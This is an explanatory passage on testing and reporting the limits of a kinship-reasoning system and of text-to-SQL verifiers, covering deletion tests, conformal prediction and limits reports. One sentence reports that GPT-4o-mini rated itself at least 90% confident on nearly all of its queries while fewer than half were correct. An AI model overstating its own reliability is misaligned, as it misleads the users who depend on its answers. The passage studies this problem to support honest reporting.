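The kinship system's builders could commit to two claims about deleting sentences. A sentence counts as used if the derivation cites a fact from it.

| Part | Deleting an unused sentence | Deleting a used sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Declared domain | Texts and questions that fit the specification and that the system answers | The same |
| Mechanism | The answer depends only on the facts in the derivation | The system can't give an answer that the remaining facts don't support |
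| Prediction | The answer never changes | The answer changes or becomes a refusal, unless another derivation of it exists |
| Test | Delete one unused sentence from each new text and run the whole system again | Delete one used sentence, have a separate program look for another derivation, then run the whole system again |
| Refuting result | Any different answer, or a refusal | The same answer when no other derivation exists |

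The claim about unused sentences always holds for the logic engine alone, because removing a fact that the derivation doesn't cite leaves every line of the derivation valid. The claim can fail because of the translator. Suppose the text is "Ann is Dana's mother. She is also Ben's mother. Ben is Cara's brother", and the question is how Ann is related to Cara. The derivation uses only the last two sentences. If the tester deletes the first, Ann's name no longer appears in the text, and the translator can't determine who "she" is. The system then refuses to answer, which refutes the claim.

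The builders could exclude from the declared domain any pronoun that refers to something in another sentence. Or they could have the trace cite the sentence that identifies "she", so that the sentence counts as used. Either change is better than calling the problem a special case after discovering it.

The exception for another derivation is necessary because a text can support the same answer in two ways. If Ann is the mother of both Ben and Dan, and both are Cara's brothers, the answer can still be derived through Dan after "Ben is Cara's brother" is deleted. But the builders could also use the exception to excuse any failure. To prevent this, they should have a separate program search for other derivations before they see the system's new answer. The program should use facts that a person has taken from the remaining sentences, because if it used the translator's facts, it would repeat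 the translator's mistakes.

Tests with famous families would be especially useful here. Suppose the text is "Elizabeth is Charles's mother. Charles is William's father. Elizabeth is Anne's mother", and the tester deletes the first sentence. The other two sentences don't establish how Elizabeth is related to William. If the system still answers "grandmother", the translator has probably supplied a fact it learned in training, and that fact will appear in the trace as if it came from the text.

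### What 300 passes can show

One failure is enough to refute a claim that contains "never", but no number of random tests can prove it. Tests can still limit how often failures are likely to occur. If the true failure rate is *p* and the tests are independent, the chance of passing all 300 is

(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰

A system with a failure rate *p* of 1% would pass all 300 tests with probability 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. Any system that fails at least 1% of the time would therefore pass them all less than 5% of the time, which is what it means to say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. When no test fails, this upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of tests, so lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000 tests. If one of the 300 tests fails, the limit rises to about 1.6%, and the claim can no longer include the word "never".

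The tests have to be independent. If the builders write 60 texts and make five deletions from each, all five results for a text may depend on whether the translator handles that text. In the worst case, they have only 60 independent tests, and the limit is just under 5%. After fixing a fault, they also can't count passes on the same texts, because they have adjusted the system to those texts.

The limit applies only to the kind of texts the builders drew at random. If one test text in 1,000 contains a kind of pronoun the system misreads, there is a 74% chance that a sample of 300 contains none. The builders might correctly report a failure rate below 1% for their test distribution, while users who write such pronouns in half their texts see the system fail often. The limit also doesn't carry over to each type of question within the sample. If only ten of the 300 tests needed five steps, passing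 all ten supports a limit of only about 26% on the failure rate for five-step questions.

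## Reporting what the system cannot handle

Suppose the builders of the kinship system test it on 1,000 new questions about real families. It answers 820 questions, gets 795 of them right and produces a fully correct trace for 780. Its answer rate is 82%, its accuracy when it answers is 97.0%, and its whole-trace accuracy is 95.1%. These are good results, but they don't show whether the 25 wrong answers were scattered at random or came mostly from families with half-siblings, which people in those families need to know.

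Builders can answer such questions in a limits report, which should cover seven things:

- The declared domain, in enough detail for users to decide whether their own input belongs to it.
- Inputs known to fail, with a full example of each kind.
- Inputs that nobody has tested.
- The untraced parts, and what a reader can still check about their output.
- Assumptions built into the rules, such as that brothers share both parents.
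- Refusal behaviour, including how often the system refuses questions it could have answered.
- Cost, including the time people spend checking translations and dealing with refusals.

Examples of the system's mistakes are more useful than general warnings. Few people would think "less reliable for complex families" applied to them, but most would recognise a family like their own in a sample text shown with the system's wrong answer.

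### Cannot represent, fails in tests, not tested

A phrase like "may be less accurate for some families" could mean that the system has no way to express something, that it failed a test, or that nobody has checked. Each of these needs its own wording:

| Limit | Evidence for it | Suitable wording |
|---|---|---|
| Cannot represent | The design | "The system has no word for 'nephew' and refuses any question that needs it." |
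| Fails in tests | Counted failures | "It misread 6 of 40 texts in which 'she' meant someone from an earlier sentence." |
| Not tested | None | "Nobody has tested texts with hyphenated names." |

Testing can't remove a design limit, but it lets builders replace "not tested" with a known failure or a supported claim. Builders who haven't tested hyphenated names should avoid writing that the system "may struggle" with them, because that sounds like a finding.

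When a system can't represent something, it may refuse to answer or give a wrong answer. The kinship system refuses when the answer would be "nephew", but it can give a wrong answer about a half-brother, as in the earlier example. The report should therefore specify whether each gap leads to a refusal or a possible error.

### Refusing because a check fails

The simplest checks test the form of the input. A grammar check can reject a text with six sentences or a question that isn't of the form "How is Ann related to Carl?" A type check tests whether each value has a permitted type. For example, the kinship system could refuse to answer if its facts make Alex both one person's mother and another's father, which would catch some texts with two people called Alex. These checks take little compute, and the trace can show which one failed.

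However, an input can be well formed and still have the wrong meaning. The best evidence comes from text-to-SQL systems, which turn a question into a query in SQL, the usual language for databases. Richardson (2026), in *What Predicts Correctness in Text-to-SQL?*, had GPT-4o-mini write queries for 800 difficult questions, and 45.1% of the queries returned the right result. Checking whether a query ran and returned any rows was no better than guessing at telling correct queries from incorrect ones. The check had an AUROC, the chance that a method ranks a random correct query above a random incorrect one, of 0.500.

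A logic engine can also refuse to answer because it finds no derivation. In the kinship system, this happens if the text doesn't contain enough information, a rule is missing, the derivation would take more than eight steps, or the translator has missed a fact. The engine usually can't tell whether a fact is missing from the text or the translator missed it. The refusal should therefore read "no answer found from these facts" and list the facts, so that the user can check whether one is missing. It shouldn't say "Ann and Carl are not related", because that could be false.

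### Refusing because confidence is low

Where no rule applies, builders can use selective prediction, an idea that *Leveraging Data to Say No* (2026) traces to a 1957 paper by Chow. The system gives each answer a confidence score and refuses if the score is below a threshold. Raising the threshold usually lowers the error rate among the answers and also lowers the answer rate. (Researchers often call the answer rate "coverage", but it is unrelated to the coverage that Steerling-8B's developers measure.)

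The method depends on having a good score, and a model's rating of its own work is often a poor one. When Richardson prompted GPT-4o-mini to review its queries and rate its confidence, the rating was at least 90% for 99% of them, although only 46.8% were correct. Agreement among several attempts at the same question did somewhat better than chance (AUROC 0.675), and combining the judgements of two language models from different companies reached 0.822. With a target error rate of 30%, the combination answered only 27% of the questions and got 24% of those wrong. That is a poor result for anyone who needs reliable answers, though GPT-4o-mini is an old model and newer ones would probably write better queries.

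A system that declines questions also loses some answers it would have gotten right. In *When Should LLMs Abstain?* (2026), one method made eleven language models decline an average of 12.3% of questions. The models got only 31.3% of those declined questions wrong when they used an ordinary chain of thought.

*Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) compares systems that can refuse to answer by their error rates at the same answer rate. It points out that a refusal is neither right nor wrong, so any score that combines refusals with answers has to assign refusals an arbitrary value. If one system answers 60% of questions with 5% errors and another answers 80% with 8% errors, builders should raise the second system's threshold for answering until it also answers 60%, then compare the error rates.

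### TraceSQL

A refusal is more useful if the user can see the reason for it. *TraceSQL* (Shukla, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) is a verifier meant to provide that reason. It estimates whether a generated database query answers the question, without a correct query to compare it with.

TraceSQL describes each question and query with 67 named features. An ordinary program extracts ten of them, which cover the query's structure, such as whether it limits the number of rows. The other 57 come from modules that use GPT-4o or GPT-5.2 to assess, for example, whether the question is ambiguous and whether the query groups the results as requested. Seven small decision trees then combine the features into a probability, and TraceSQL accepts the query if the probability is at least 50%.

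Shukla and colleagues tested it on 1,521 queries for 11 databases that it hadn't seen in training. They compared it with GradeSQL-7B, a language model trained to score queries:

| | GradeSQL-7B | TraceSQL |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (%) | 57.46 | 62.46 |
| F1 (%) | 61.87 | 66.47 |
| AUROC (%) | 58.26 | 64.48 |
| Correct reference queries accepted (%) | 62.84 | 60.17 |

TraceSQL did better than GradeSQL-7B on the generated queries, but both did poorly. The results for each database imply that 872 of the 1,521 queries were correct, so a program that accepted every query would have an accuracy of 57.3%, almost the same as GradeSQL-7B's, and an F1 of 72.9%, higher than TraceSQL's.

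Based on the same results, a system that refused whenever TraceSQL rejected a query would answer about 55% of the questions, and 32% of its answers would be wrong, compared with 43% if it answered everything. About 44% of its refusals would block a correct query. TraceSQL also rejected about four in ten of 1,534 reference queries that came with the benchmark (last row of the table), although some of those may be faulty.

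A trace helps little when the checks themselves are wrong, as one of TraceSQL's mistakes shows. Someone asked for the top three drivers, with their points, in the 2017 Chinese Grand Prix. The generated query found the right race, sorted the drivers by points and kept three rows. The language model gave the query full marks for matching the question, and TraceSQL accepted it with a probability of 57.2%, but the query's result didn't match the reference. A reader can trace the decision to the checks that passed, but can't see from the trace what fault they missed or how GPT-4o or GPT-5.2 reached its assessments.

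### What conformal prediction guarantees

A threshold chosen by trial and error comes with no guarantee. Conformal prediction provides one, even for a completely opaque model. In its basic form, it returns a set of possible answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability, such as 90%:

1. Take 99 questions with known answers, called the calibration set. For each, calculate a score that is higher when the right answer fits the model's prediction badly.
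2. Sort the scores and take the 90th lowest as the threshold.
3. For a new question, return every answer whose score is at or below the threshold.

This works because the score of the new question's right answer is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking of all 100 scores, so it has at least a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90. This requires exchangeability, which means that swapping the new question with any calibration question would not change the probabilities. Questions drawn at random from the same source satisfy this.

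A related method, conformal risk control, can set a threshold for refusals. Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Against Which Oracle?*, applied it to database queries. With *n* calibration questions and a risk limit α, it picks the lowest threshold for which

(number of wrong answers + 1) / (*n* + 1) ≤ α

Suppose *n* is 99 and α is 10%, with these invented results:

| Minimum confidence | Answered | Wrong | (Wrong + 1) / 100 |
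|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 95 | 14 | 15% |
| 0.7 | 82 | 9 | 10% |
| 0.9 | 60 | 4 | 5% |

The method chooses 0.7 and guarantees that the chance of the system both answering a new question and getting it wrong is at most 10%. This limits wrong answers as a share of all questions, so a system that answered only 20% of questions and got half of those wrong would also satisfy it. *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* (2026) and *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) instead aim to control the error rate among the answers, which is what most users want to know. The kinship system gave wrong answers to 2.5% of all questions, or 3.0% of the questions it answered.

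A low error rate can require many refusals. Liu and colleagues cite a formula for the minimum share, (μ − α) / (1 − α), where μ is the error rate without refusals and α is the acceptable error rate among the questions answered. If a system would get 30% of questions wrong and its users accept errors in 10% of its answers, it has to refuse at least 22% of questions. It can refuse that few only if it would have got every refused question wrong.

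The basic guarantee is also an average over the whole test distribution, but calibrating separately within each class gives a guarantee for each class (*Uncertainty-Aware Transformers*, 2026). Builders who want a separate guarantee for five-step kinship questions would therefore need enough such questions to calibrate on.

### When the guarantee fails

The guarantee is only as reliable as the labels in the calibration set. Researchers usually count a query as correct if it returns the same result as a reference query on one database. This test is lenient, because "more than ten wins" and "at least ten wins" return the same list if nobody in that database has exactly ten.

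Liu and colleagues tested the effect with 508 questions and four models that specialise in SQL. They set the risk limit at 10%, and the systems met it or came close when judged by the lenient labels. Two SQL experts then judged the answers of two of the models, without knowing how the automatic tests had classified them. Based on the experts' judgments, the risk was 20.0% for one model and 17.2% for the other.

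A stricter automatic test, which compared each query with the reference on many databases, didn't solve the problem. The experts still judged that 15–18% of the answers it accepted were wrong, and that only 36–37% of those it rejected were wrong. Builders who want to claim a limit on real errors therefore need people to label at least some of the calibration set. If the claim covers the trace, those people have to check the steps too. In the kinship test, 15 of the correct answers had a mistake in the trace, which labels based only on answers would miss.

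Changing the model's settings after calibration can also break the guarantee. In *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026) ran eight small language models at different temperatures, which control how evenly a model spreads its probability over the possible answers, and different levels of quantization, which stores the weights less precisely to save memory. They aimed for 90% of the answer sets to contain the right answer. On one benchmark, 90.2% did when the final system used the same settings as calibration. When the settings differed, the average fell to 63.9% and the worst case was 50.8%, even though the questions and the trained models were the same.

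The effect varied widely between models and datasets, and some mismatches made the sets contain the right answer more often than guaranteed. Builders who don't know which settings the final system will use can calibrate for each combination and keep the most conservative threshold, but this makes the answer sets larger. A simpler policy is to fix the settings, list them in the limits report and recalibrate after any change. The ICO's checklist similarly includes recording every update to a model and its effect on the outputs.

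### Inputs that only look familiar

Some inputs lie outside the declared domain but pass every check. Suppose a text reads "Ann is Ben's mother. Ben is Cara's father", and the two sentences are about different men called Ben. The kinship system will answer that Ann is Cara's grandmother. The sentences are grammatical, the types match and a derivation exists. The translator may report high confidence, because it has translated both sentences correctly. The information that would justify a refusal isn't in the text, so no check of the text can find it.

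A confidence score can also become less reliable on inputs that look normal. Richardson trained verifiers on queries with known results. The verifiers' AUROC was 0.77 to 0.80 on databases they had seen in training, but 0.66 to 0.67 on new ones. The new questions had the same format, so checking the format would not have revealed the problem.

The best remedy is to ask the user. Before answering, the kinship system could ask, "Do any two people in this text have the same name?" Builders can also have someone check a random sample of the answers the system gives in use, including confident ones. If they examine only refusals and complaints, they will miss wrong answers that everyone believed.

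### Reporting formats

Builders don't have to design a limits report from scratch. Several formats already cover parts of it:

| Format | What it describes | Useful content | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model card | One trained model | Intended uses, caveats and test results for different groups | Often omits the rules and checks around the model |
| System card | A whole AI product, such as a chatbot with its safeguards | Results of safety tests before release | Developers choose the contents, so cards are hard to compare |
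| Operational design domain | The conditions an automated driving system is built for, such as road types, speeds and weather | A boundary that the vehicle can monitor | Doesn't explain decisions made inside the boundary |
| Instructions for use under the EU AI Act | A system that the Act classes as high-risk | Accuracy, foreseeable problems, human oversight and logs | Doesn't expressly require a list of untested inputs |

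The operational design domain of an automated vehicle is the best model for a declared domain, because the vehicle has to notice when it leaves its domain and then hand over control or stop safely. However, a system can't check every condition itself. For example, a program can count sentences, but it can't tell whether "brother" means a full brother. A limits report should therefore separate the conditions the system checks from those the user has to check.

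Having a format for reporting limitations doesn't ensure that developers fill it in. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed model cards in 2018. In 2024, Weixin Liang and colleagues analysed 32,111 of them on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, and found that developers completed the sections on limitations, evaluation and environmental impact least often. They completed the training section most consistently, apparently because they find it easier to describe what they did than where the model fails.

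The EU will make it a legal duty to report the limits of some AI systems. *Article 13* of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to come with instructions that are "concise, complete, correct and clear". The instructions must state the system's purpose, its tested accuracy, and any known or foreseeable circumstances that could reduce that accuracy. They must also cover the computing resources and maintenance the system needs. Where appropriate, they must specify the input data and report performance for particular groups of people.

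The article requires enough transparency for the organisation using the system to interpret its output. It requires information about how the system can explain its output only "where applicable". A lender could therefore comply without being able to trace each decision from start to finish.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed these duties, partly because the technical standards were late. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as assessing people's creditworthiness, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by existing EU safety laws, such as medical devices. Systems already on the market by then are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly. But providers and users of high-risk systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even without such a change.

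### A limits report for the kinship system

The report below uses the invented test from the start of this section. The people who wrote the texts knew the families, so they could recognise a wrong answer even when nothing in the text indicated that it was wrong.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Domain, checked by the system | Up to five English sentences; a question of the form "How is Ann related to Carl?"; both names in the text; twelve relation words |
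| Domain, for the user to check | No two people share a name; "brother" and "sister" mean full siblings |
| Results | 1,000 questions: 820 answered (82%), 795 answered correctly (97.0% of answers), 780 with a fully correct trace (95.1% of answers) |
| Wrong answers (25) | Half-siblings described as siblings: 9. Two people with one name: 7. Misread pronouns: 6. Reversed relations, such as *mother(Ben, Ann)* for "Ann is Ben's mother": 3 |
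| Right answers with a faulty trace (15) | "Brother" read as "sister" or the reverse: 10. Fact linked to the wrong sentence: 5 |
| Cannot represent | Half-siblings, in-laws, nephews and nieces; the difference between adoptive and biological parents |
| Not tested | Hyphenated names; texts translated into English from other languages |
| Untraced part | The language model that turns sentences into facts; users can compare each fact with its sentence |
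| Assumption in the rules | Siblings have the same two parents |
| Refusals (180) | Text doesn't settle the question: 96. Needs a relation word outside the twelve: 34. Translation failed on a text that a person could answer from: 50 |
| Cost | One language-model call per question; a second or two for the user to check each fact; about six hours for a person to handle the 180 refusals, at two minutes each |
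| Version | Results apply only to the tested rules, translator and settings |

The entry on adoption needs an example, because a correct answer about an adoptive family can still mislead. If Ann adopted Ben, "Ann is Ben's mother" is true, and the system can correctly infer that Ann is the grandmother of Ben's daughter. But a doctor who used that answer to trace an inherited disease would trace it through the wrong family. The report should therefore tell users not to rely on the system for questions about biological descent.

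Leaving out the 16 wrong answers caused by half-siblings and shared names would mislead users, because the system answered those questions without any warning and will do the same for other families where two people share a name. The builders may still want to leave them out because those texts were outside the declared domain. Doing so would raise the accuracy from 97.0% to 98.9%.
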